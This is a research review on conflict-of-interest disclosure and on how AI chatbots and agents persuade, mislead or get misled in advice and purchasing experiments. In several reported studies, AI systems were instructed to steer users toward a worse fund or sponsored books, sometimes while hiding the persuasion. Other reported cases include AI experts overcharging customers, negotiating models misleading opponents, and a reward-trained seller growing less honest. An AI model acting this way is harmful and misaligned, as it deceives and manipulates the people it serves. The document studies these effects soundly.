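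The coin jars were a flawed test of discounting. The average jar held $18.16, and most people guessed too low, so an exaggerated suggestion could bring a client's estimate closer to the true value, and discounting that suggestion could make the estimate less accurate. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which they judged more accurately than the jars. Each client kept the same adviser for four houses, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand.

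When clients did not know that their advisers had a conflict of interest, the advisers suggested prices about $31,000 above their own estimates, and clients subtracted about $11,000 from the suggestion. When clients knew, advisers suggested prices about $52,000 above their estimates, and clients subtracted about $26,000. Disclosure therefore led clients to remove half of the exaggeration instead of roughly a third, but the remaining exaggeration grew from about $20,000 to $26,000. Clients' average earnings fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. Clients whose advisers had no conflict earned $1.86.

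One reason for the weak correction is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect on their answers. An insurance buyer may therefore do better if she writes down her own figure before a salesman tells her "you need 500,000 of cover".

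### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, discuss two reasons advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. An adviser who expects the client to discount his advice may raise his figure to compensate, which they call *strategic exaggeration*. He may also feel less guilty about misleading a client who has been warned, which they call *moral licensing*. The evidence for moral licensing is stronger. Participants in one study judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. In a test of strategic exaggeration, many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected clients to dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

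Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, a chooser saw the prizes for two dice and picked one to roll. Die A was worth more than twice as much as die B on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers received a die roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. When these advisers recommended B, 81% of choosers followed the advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% if they did not know about it.

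The choosers who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest trusted his advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have implied that he was corrupt and visibly denied him a prize. They gave up money to avoid an awkward moment, not because the disclosure made them misjudge the dice, so this is not overtrust in the ordinary sense.

Consistent with this explanation, people were less likely to take the bad advice if they decided in private, had time between hearing the advice and choosing, or learned of the conflict from someone else without the adviser's knowledge. An insurance buyer can get privacy and time by taking the papers home before she decides. Checking the advice can also be embarrassing because it makes her seem distrustful, but she can reduce that embarrassment by checking without telling the adviser.

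Disclosing a stake may also hurt an honest adviser. Participants playing patients heard a recorded doctor recommend a treatment, and they trusted him less if he added that he would gain from it, although the advice was the same. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) estimate from surveys that readers value an economics paper by authors with a conflict of interest 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without one. Whether that discount is too large or too small depends on how far the conflicts distort the papers, which a survey of readers can't measure.

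### When disclosure helps

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three other laboratory experiments in which disclosure improved advice. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients learned the true values afterwards and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when clients could penalize advisers for bad advice, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first, as doctors do.

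Cain, who co-wrote the original study, and Banker object that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range for the true value, so a suggestion outside it was plainly a lie, and the feedback often exposed the lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who had given bad advice always paid the penalty if the client chose to start the process, even if the client had no idea that the adviser had lied. Real advisers can usually say that they believed what they recommended, and many do believe it.

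The objection limits the favorable results but does not overturn them. In the worked example, a check always exposes a false recommendation and the adviser then pays 300, so disclosure might help by prompting more checks. It should help less when an adviser recommends one reasonable-looking pension fund over another and nobody can show that he knew the other was better.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Loewenstein and colleagues report that clients gave biased advice less weight when they also heard from an unbiased adviser. But this seemed to work only when clients received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the biased advice was biased.

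### A chatbot promoting the worse of two funds

A client's mistake is hard to identify if nobody knows what was best for her. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering investors two funds, one of which was certain to leave them with less money than the other.

In each of six periods, an investor received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an index fund. She then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. The first charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the second charged 6 units and 3%. If she invested 50 units per period, each payment after fees would count as (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units in the first fund and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 in the second. Both amounts grow or shrink with the same index, so the first fund would be better whatever the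 market did. The second fund is better if she invests more than 66.7 units per period. At 100 units, for example, the figures are 89.2 for the first fund and 91.2 for the second.

Investors could see the fees and have done this sum themselves. Some had no advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which was given the amount they were investing and instructed to promote one fund, picked at random. In one version, investors knew only that it was an AI adviser. In another, the chatbot appeared as their bank's assistant, and investors knew that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which fund earned the bonus or how large it was. Another group talked to human advisers who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. These investors knew the same things about the bonus.

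The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7% did.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing the bank's interest did not significantly change either effect. The experiment had about 300 investors in each group, so it could have missed a change of several points, but not one large enough to cancel much of the chatbot's influence.

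Human advisers had less influence than the bank's chatbot. Compared with investors who talked to human advisers, those who used the chatbot made good choices 9.9 percentage points more often when it promoted the better fund and 13.6 points less often when it promoted the worse one. Financial professionals' influence was closer to the chatbot's, and the difference was not statistically significant when both promoted the worse fund. Only 200 investors talked to professionals, so this comparison is less precise.

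Being able to choose well alone did not protect investors from bad advice. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, perhaps because many people look for the lowest management fee, which here pointed to the better fund. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, only about 48% of this group picked the better one. Those who invested less gained most from good advice. Only 28.1% of them picked the better fund alone, but 85.6% did when the bank's chatbot promoted it.

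Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for the source of the chatbots' advantage. Investors sent chatbots and humans about the same number of messages, and differences in the kinds of argument did not explain the advantage. GPT-5 mini then rated how persuasive each conversation was, without being told whether the adviser was human. Its ratings averaged 6.2 out of 9 for the chatbots and 4.7 for the humans, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the advantage in one analysis and about half in another. The result is only suggestive, because GPT-5 mini also wrote the chatbots' messages and may rate its own style higher.

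### Whether investors were wrong to follow

The experiment shows that a biased chatbot can lead people to a worse choice, but not that following it was irrational given what they knew. Investors who used the neutral version had no reason to suspect that the chatbot had been told to promote one fund. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model for the better fund without such an instruction, it was right 99% of the time, so an investor who expected honest advice had good reason to take it.

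The bank's customers were warned, but not told how far to discount the advice. Suppose an investor has a 64% chance of choosing the better fund on her own. She thinks the chatbot either ignores the bonus and is right 99% of the time, or promotes whichever fund pays the bank, which is the better one half the time. Following the chatbot's advice is then the better choice if she thinks there is more than a 29% chance that it ignores the bonus. If she suspects that the bank always earns its bonus on the worse fund, that chance must be above 65%. An investor with an 88% chance of choosing well alone should be much harder to persuade, but she may not know how good her own judgment is.

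The choice of fund also made very little financial difference to investors. Given the experiment's fees and average index growth, choosing the worse fund cost an investor who put in all 100 units about 6 pence on average, and no investor could expect to lose more than about 9 pence. Such small losses gave investors little reason to work through the fees, and people might be more careful with their own savings. But a difference of a few tenths of a percent in a real fund's annual fee also looks trivial, even though it can cost a great deal over thirty years.

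The experimenters chose the promoted fund at random, so the good and bad advice nearly canceled out. If good and bad advice are weighted equally, 61% of investors with the neutral chatbot and 63% with the bank's chatbot chose the better fund, about the same as without advice. A real seller would not pick at random. If the worse product always carries the higher commission, as it did for the convertible bonds in Egan's study, customers bear the losses from bad advice without the matching gains from good advice.

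### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested AI persuasion in a more realistic shop. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers browse a catalog of real Kindle titles and choose one to receive. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

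The table's final column shows how well readers could identify the sponsored books afterwards. It is the average share of the books each reader named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
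| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If readers had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, so nearly all of the rise to 61.2% came from the instruction to persuade. The size of the effect did not differ significantly among the five models. This fits the earlier finding that models vary widely in how readily they favor a sponsor, because the models in that test received only a suggestion to do so, while these received an explicit order.

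Labels and a warning reduced the share of readers who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share fell much more when the chatbot hid its persuasion, because avoiding seeming pushy left it fewer ways to persuade. A company therefore has to choose between selling more and staying unnoticed. But readers with the hidden version still chose a sponsored book almost twice as often as those using the search page.

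Only 22% of readers noticed any bias when the chatbot was openly persuading them, but those who did usually identified the right books. Even with "Sponsored" labels on the screen, accuracy reached 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers may not have connected the labels with bias in the chatbot's advice. Some may have thought that a label made the promotion fair, so they saw no bias to report.

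The books differ from the funds because their sponsorship was random. A sponsored book was as likely to suit a reader as any other, so we can't call choosing one a mistake. Readers could then keep their chosen book or trade it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups, so readers who had been steered seemed to value their books about as much as the others did.

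Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, which was roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Among readers who had used the search page, it fell by an insignificant 1.2 points. Some people evidently thought less of the book once they knew why they had picked it. The drop was just as large among those who had seen the labels and the warning, which suggests they had not fully taken in that information.

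### Disclosing what the chatbot was told to do

A different kind of disclosure had a large effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 adults in Britain talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy, and measured support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to do so.

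Support rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The label added little information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Among participants who saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not become significantly angrier.

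The added text covered the position the chatbot would argue for, the method it would use, and its instruction to hide its goal. A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label learns that someone has paid to promote a product, but not that the chatbot is instructed to persuade her to buy it, how it will try, or that it may conceal the attempt. An AI label doesn't include this information either.

The two experiments do not show which of these details matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed them together, so the admission that the chatbot was hiding its goal may account for most of the effect. Readers in the book experiment were also warned that the chatbot would promote some products, so they knew part of its purpose. People may resist a political campaign more readily than a book recommendation, and changing an opinion on a survey differs from making a purchase. Earlier chatbots had also been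 especially persuasive on the policy issues used.

Learning the chatbot's purpose halved its effect on people's views, to 6.3 points, but the right correction may have been smaller or larger. If the chatbot's facts were true and relevant, people had reason to change their minds even after learning its purpose. But if it had left out the best arguments on the other side, even a 6.3-point shift could be too large. The experiment shows that people use information about intent, but it doesn't show how much of the original shift was a mistake.

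An insurance buyer who learns only that her adviser earns a commission can't closely estimate what following his advice would cost her. Experiments on human advisers suggest a false-recommendation rate anywhere from 0.07 to 0.95, so following him could cost her from 97 to 588 on average. If she instead learns that his firm tells him to recommend the premium policy to everyone, the rate is 1. Following then costs 600 and refusing costs 240, so she knows not to follow without a check. That disclosure is useful only if it is true, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue for making disclosures of purpose binding and open to audit.

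### Judging the quality of advice

People can also misjudge an adviser who has no stake. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova asked 307 participants to guess the color of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, six or seven of them green and the rest blue. A computerized adviser named a color. There was an equal chance that this adviser was always right or that it was right half the time. Advice was free for the first draw, and participants could then buy advice from the same adviser for a second.

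The free advice contained a clue about the adviser's quality. A perfect adviser names green as often as green balls come up, while a defective one names green half the time. If seven balls are green, an adviser is 58% likely to be perfect if he says "green" and 38% likely if he says "blue". The next piece of advice from an adviser who said "blue" will be right 69% of the time, but guessing green every time is right 70% of the time, so his advice is no longer worth buying at any price.

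Participants bought advice equally often whether the adviser had said "green" or "blue", and they were willing to pay about the same for it. Roughly half did not change their opinion of the adviser's quality. Between 22% and 34% bought either all the advice on offer or none. Others tended to repeat their decision from the previous round if they had guessed correctly in that round, even though each round had new advisers and the previous result was irrelevant to the new one.

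When participants had advice, they used it fairly sensibly to guess the color. They followed "green" more often than "blue", as they should when green is more likely. But they had trouble learning about the adviser from what he said. This mistake cost them little, because advice cost 5 and a correct guess earned 500. An insurance buyer would lose more if she kept following an adviser whose earlier recommendations should have made her suspicious.

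The wider research finds that people respond to an adviser's apparent quality, but only within a narrow range. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people who made an estimate, heard an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. They moved 32% of the way toward the adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when the adviser seemed to be of high quality.

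For comparison, suppose the client's and the adviser's estimates have independent errors and neither is biased. The client should move halfway toward the adviser's estimate if he is as accurate as she is, 80% of the way if his typical error is half of hers, and 20% if it is twice hers. The descriptions in those studies don't include how accurate the advisers were, so the averages do not prove that people gave the advice the wrong weight. But they suggest that many people would rely too little on an excellent adviser and too much on a poor one.

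### How people respond to the price of a check

The same narrow response affects how much people will pay for information. Bregolin and colleagues cite experiments by Ambuehl and Li in which people overvalued poor information and undervalued good information. Someone with that tendency will pay for weak checks that aren't worth the price and turn down strong ones that are.

In Sah and Loewenstein's dot-counting experiment, clients could buy a second opinion, either expert or poorly informed, for $0.50 or $3. Some turned down opinions worth more than their price, and others bought opinions worth less. If the price made no difference to how well buyers or non-buyers did, the accuracy figures imply that nearly everyone who bought the expert's opinion won the $5 reward and hardly anyone else did. That would make the opinion worth close to $5, yet half the clients would not pay $3 for it. The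 poorly informed opinion raised the chance of winning by about 20 percentage points, so it was worth about $1. Nearly half the clients declined it at $0.50, and 18% paid $3 for it.

This calculation is rough, because clients chose whether to buy and those who did may have differed from the rest. It also uses the amount by which the first adviser had exaggerated, which clients could only guess. Still, price clearly affected how many people checked. It had an even larger effect in Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles's experiment, where nearly all receivers looked at information about the sender's honesty when it was free, but few would pay £1 for it.

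Checking advice can take effort even when it costs no money. Investors in the fund experiment already had the fees and needed only a few multiplications to test the chatbot's recommendation. Without advice, they chose better when the gap between the funds was larger. Many who would have found the right answer alone still chose the worse fund after talking to the chatbot, so having the means to check is not enough if the advice makes checking seem unnecessary. An adviser who wanted to be checked could show the calculation for each fund side by side, so that the client only had to confirm it.

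### Experts who delegate to an AI

Clients may respond more strongly to an adviser's motives when they can take their business elsewhere. Erlei (2025) tested this in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, using a one-round version of the market that Dulleck and colleagues used. Each customer can choose an expert or stay out and receive 1.6.

When no rules protected customers, 66% chose an expert if the experts were human. If the experts were AI agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 44% to 50% did, depending on the data the agents had seen. The extra caution was justified because most human experts were honest, while the AI agents, which were instructed to maximize the expert's earnings, always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Customers who chose an agent that had seen no earlier data could expect to earn nothing, so even the lower level of trust was too high,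 although customers did not know the agents' instructions. When experts had to solve the customer's problem, 77% to 78% of customers chose one in every group, whether the expert was human or AI.

Erlei then let human experts decide whether to let the AI choose their prices and treatments. In some markets, the AI always maximized the expert's earnings. In others, the expert could choose the AI's objective, such as maximizing the combined earnings of expert and customer. Customers always knew which experts had delegated to the AI, but only some could see its objective. The table gives the results for markets with no rules to protect customers.

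| AI's objective | Visible to customers? | Customers who chose an expert | Average earnings per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the expert's own earnings | No | 70% | 1.2 |
| Always the expert's own earnings | Yes | 56% | 2.1 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 1.7 |
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 |

Showing customers the AI's objective reduced their trust when the objective was selfish and increased it when experts could choose a better one. It also changed which experts they went to. When experts could choose the objective, making it visible cut the share of customers who went to an AI that maximized its expert's own earnings from 53% to 11%. The share who went to an AI that maximized combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. When every AI was selfish, making the objective visible raised the share who went to a human who had not delegated to an AI from 20% to 53%.

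In the market with a hidden selfish objective, customers earned 1.2 on average, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out. They could see the low prices that attracted them but not the motive behind those prices. Once they could see the motive, most responded to it sensibly.

This disclosure was much more useful than the one about the bank's bonus, because customers learned what the AI would try to do, the AI largely acted on that objective, and customers who disliked it could choose another expert at once. A real company could describe its assistant's objective in flattering terms but give it different instructions. Erlei's experts had no reason to do this, because they did not know that customers might see the objective they chose. A buyer needs some assurance that such a statement matches the AI's actual instructions before she relies on it.

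## How AI models decide whether to trust or check

A person who sends a software agent to shop also lets it decide whether to follow, check or refuse a seller's advice. The agent reads the seller's claims or talks to the seller's own agent, and its owner bears the loss if it chooses badly. To choose well, it has to detect that the seller gains from being believed, estimate how often such sellers are wrong, and work out whether checking would save more than it costs. Most experiments test only one or two of these abilities.

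### Noticing a motive

Wu and colleagues, who restated the rational model of vigilance in three formulas, tested whether language models take a speaker's motives into account. In their simplest experiment, two players saw images of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more circles there were of one color than the other. The first player's images were easier. The second player made a guess, saw a number from the first player, and could then revise the guess. That number was either advice the first player had chosen to give or the first player's own answer, which the second player had secretly seen.

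Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses less toward another player's advice than toward an answer they had spied on. They also gave the other player's number more weight when the two shared rewards than when they competed. Asking the models to reason step by step made them move further toward that number, by more than 60% of the distance in three of four cases, compared with about 35% for people. The models may have had good reason to rely on the other player, because their first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

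Wu and colleagues then gave ten language models the study of credit cards, houses and prescriptions that Oktar's team had run on people. Each model judged recommendations from sixteen speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned. In separate conversations, it rated how trustworthy each speaker was and how attractive each payment was. The rational model used these ratings to calculate the judgments that the language model would have reached if it had combined the ratings correctly.

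| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Three small open models | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.70 |

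The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did worse than the larger models that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1's average combines very different results. Its correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when the speaker addressed it directly, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation, which is the usual situation for a shopping assistant.

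A high correlation shows that a model ranks speakers sensibly, but the model could still discount all of them too little. Suppose an agent buying the insurance policy thinks every adviser is wrong half as often as they really are. Its estimates correlate perfectly with the true rates. But if a check costs 300 and an adviser is wrong 43% of the time, the agent will estimate 21% and follow the recommendation, which costs 129 more on average than checking.

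The good results did not carry over to real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B to rate each product, how much the channel gained from the deal, and how far viewers could trust the channel. Across twelve combinations of AI model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding one sentence that asked the AI model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the range to between 0.03 and 0.31, with significant improvement in eight of the twelve combinations. The AI models also did better on short adverts than on long ones, so other material may have distracted them from the motive.

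These low correlations do not prove that the models gave the adverts too much weight. Nobody knew how good the products were, so the test could only compare a model's ratings with one another. Every channel had taken money, so the speakers' motives probably varied less than those of the strangers and romantic partners in the earlier test. The adverts also described the products. The rational model leaves out those details, but an AI model may reasonably have used them.

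All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and later studies test more directly whether a seller's wording changes a model's choice. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added invented biasing phrases to inferior options in shopping, hiring and academic tasks, and even highly capable models could then pass over the best option. That is a clearer mistake than an inconsistent rating, because the model had the better option in front of it. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examined the issue one step earlier, when an agent chooses which software tool to use based on descriptions written by the tools' providers.

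### Believing a sales representative

*Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, September 2026) tested seven recent and older models on transcripts of 100 sales calls, asking each model whether the deal could go ahead. The answer depended partly on whether the order fitted the customer's budget and whether the company could install it in time. In all 100 calls, the sales representative, who had an obvious interest in the sale, said the timing would work, and in 76 he said the price fitted the budget. The company's price list and installation policy contradicted him 31 times.

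When they saw only the transcripts, the models accepted 87% to 97% of these false assurances. Claude Fable 5.1 accepted 94% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90%, about the same as the much older GPT-4o. Balakavi concludes that the representative persuaded the models and that neither size nor explicit reasoning protected them.

Judged by expected loss, however, this is weak evidence of overtrust. The representative's assurance was false in 12 of 100 cases for timing and 19 of 76 for budget. The models could not tell the false assurances from the true ones using the transcript, and they could not ask for the price list. If accepting a false assurance was as bad as rejecting a true one, a perfectly calibrated reader who had to answer at once would have accepted every assurance and scored 100% on this measure of being misled. The fault was in asking the models to decide without giving them a way to check.

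Offering the check created a different problem for older models. When GPT-4o received the price list and policy along with the transcript, it found more of the real faults but also reported many that did not exist. The share of deals it judged exactly right fell from 53% to 20%. It cleared 15 of the 20 faultless deals when it had only the transcript, but just 6 when it also had the records.

Balakavi's remedy was to have the model extract the products, quantities, budget and deadline, and have a short program apply the price list and policy. This caught 81% to 90% of the 31 contradictions, depending on the model. The program helped newer models less. Given the same extracted facts and the price list, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 76% of all deals exactly right by itself and 80% with the program. The figures were 64% and 81% for GPT-5, and 43% and 85% for the small GPT-4o-mini.

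An agent buying insurance could likewise pull the premiums, exclusions and limits out of the documents and leave the comparison to a program, which the adviser's enthusiasm cannot influence.

### Haggling with a better-informed opponent

In the sales calls, the models could only accept or reject what they read. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) let them reply. Two copies of a model, one as buyer and one as seller, bargained over cheap goods such as rice, soap and canned tuna. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum, and the maximum was always higher than the minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price. Once the buyer's price matched or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two. If they never agreed, they earned nothing.

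In some games, one side knew both limits while the other knew only a range containing its opponent's limit. GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and scored the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity, each from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading, and a credulity score of 2 meant weighing claims critically.

All five models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) misled their opponents when they knew more than their opponents did, mostly without telling outright lies. Their average honesty scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. The uninformed opponents were slightly trusting, with average credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69.

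Uninformed buyers and sellers took between 58% and 70% of the gain from trade, although standard theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. If a seller will accept $1.50 for a bag of rice and a buyer will pay up to $2.50, an even split gives a price of $2.00. If only the seller knows both limits, the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply a price of about $1.80. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side opened with an extreme offer and the informed side moved toward it.

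How credulous a buyer sounds in a transcript is therefore a poor measure of how much money it lost by trusting the seller. These buyers could protect themselves by offering a low price, even if they believed the seller's story. An insurance buyer who believes that a policy suits her can't protect herself this way if the premium is fixed.

The protection also failed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller rewarded only for its own gains. The training raised prices by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the method, and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. In the stronger case, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's limit. The buyer lost money on deals it could have declined at no cost, which is overtrust by any definition, although the model was small and had its reasoning switched off.

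Training the buyer instead lowered prices and made the buyer less honest, but not more wary. In games where neither side knew the other's limit, it became slightly more credulous. An owner who trains a purchasing agent to win good prices should therefore test separately whether it relies on what sellers tell it.

### Pressure on an AI auditor

Professional auditors can ask a client for evidence instead of taking its word. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had models play a senior associate reviewing a fictional manufacturer's accounts. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for customers who would not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. A low figure makes the company look more profitable. The model gave its own estimate and chose whether to accept management's explanation, corroborate it, extend the audit procedures, or escalate the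 matter to a superior.

Wang tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, for twelve settings in all. When management offered only an explanation, the models' average estimates hardly moved, staying between 83% and 100% of the way from management's figure to the team's. When management added a signed agreement, a schedule of later events and an approval memo, the average estimates in eleven of the twelve settings moved significantly toward management's figure, by 10 to 70 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's moved furthest, from 100% to 30%, which would be about $1.18 million in the case above. Because the case has no correct answer, the results can't show whether that was too far.

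A second message then told the model that someone disagreed with its estimate, without saying why. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer. The table shows how far the average estimate moved toward management's figure when the person called the estimate too high, as a percentage of the gap between the two sides' figures.

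| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's finance chief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 52 | 17 | 45 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | 41 | 30 | 49 | 6 |

The finance chief's requests never led the GPT-6 models, Opus or Sonnet to lower their estimates. Qwen's figures are less reliable because its estimates also drifted when nobody disagreed. Across pushes in both directions, the outside reviewer moved estimates about as much as the fellow associate did, and significantly more than the finance chief did in ten of the twelve settings. The models therefore seem to have responded much more to whether the critic had a stake than to whether he belonged to the firm.

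That looks better than the results on YouTube adverts, but the models may just know that auditors must not defer to clients. The critic's opposite message, that the estimate was too low, helps to show whether they were weighing motives or applying that rule. A finance chief who says this is arguing for a figure that hurts his own company, so his motives are a reason to believe him more than usual. Opus and Sonnet ignored him in every trial, although both raised their estimates when the partner said the same thing. They seem to have discounted the person without taking into account what he gained from that particular statement. Gemma with reasoning switched on raised its estimate in every trial when the finance chief said it was too low.

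Wang also had the partner hint at a promotion and the finance chief hint at a job. On average, the models moved 5.8 points less toward the critic's view after these hints than after an irrelevant remark of similar length, and the share of trials in which they switched to escalating the matter was 41 percentage points higher. After the job hint, GPT-6 Astra escalated in every trial, Opus in 97% and Sonnet in 19%. Both hints included praise, and an earlier remark that only approved of the model's work had also made it yield less, so the bribe may not explain all of the reduced movement.

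The models resisted a critic whose job title revealed a vested interest, but several gave way to anyone who appeared to have none, so an adviser who hides his commission could take advantage of them. Wang suggests instructing the model to ask for evidence whenever someone challenges it without giving any, but did not test this instruction.

### Paying to check a fallible partner

None of these tasks charged the model for checking. Chu and Huang (2026) added that charge in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, which uses 324 scenarios where a model works with one or more imperfect partners. The instructions state how likely each partner is to succeed, what each action costs and what it reveals. In one scenario, the model assigns three jobs. If it gives a job to the partner, it learns how well the partner performs, while a paid backup guarantees that the job gets done but reveals nothing. Because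 the rules are explicit, Chu and Huang could calculate the cheapest choice at each of a scenario's three decisions, including the value of anything the model would learn for later.

The table gives three measures for seven models. Excess cost is how much worse a model's choices were than the best one, on average, as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst choices available. The last column covers fifteen scenarios where the best first step has a slightly worse immediate result but gives the model information that improves later results.

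| Model | Best choice at all three stages | Excess cost | Paid to learn early (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 3 |

In 74 of the scenarios, the first decision was whether to test one of two partners before the work began. Testing was not worth its price in 32 of these, but Gemini 3.8 Flash bought a test in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Together, the seven models bought 108 of a possible 224 needless tests. Mistakes were much rarer when a test was worthwhile. Chu and Huang's totals imply at most 34 errors of all kinds in the 294 decisions where a model should have bought a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 useful tests,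 and Qwen skipped 5.

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have lowered later costs, because no result would have changed the best next step. Others gave useful information but cost more than it was worth. In a scenario about an archive, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046. Buying it raised the expected total cost slightly, from 10.01 to 10.26.

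The models were less likely to give up a small immediate saving to find out whether an adviser was right. In one scenario, two advisers each propose a delivery route, and the model can reserve one route or both. In the first round, reserving both costs 1.837 on average, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both reveals only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which cuts the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to reserve both routes in the first round.

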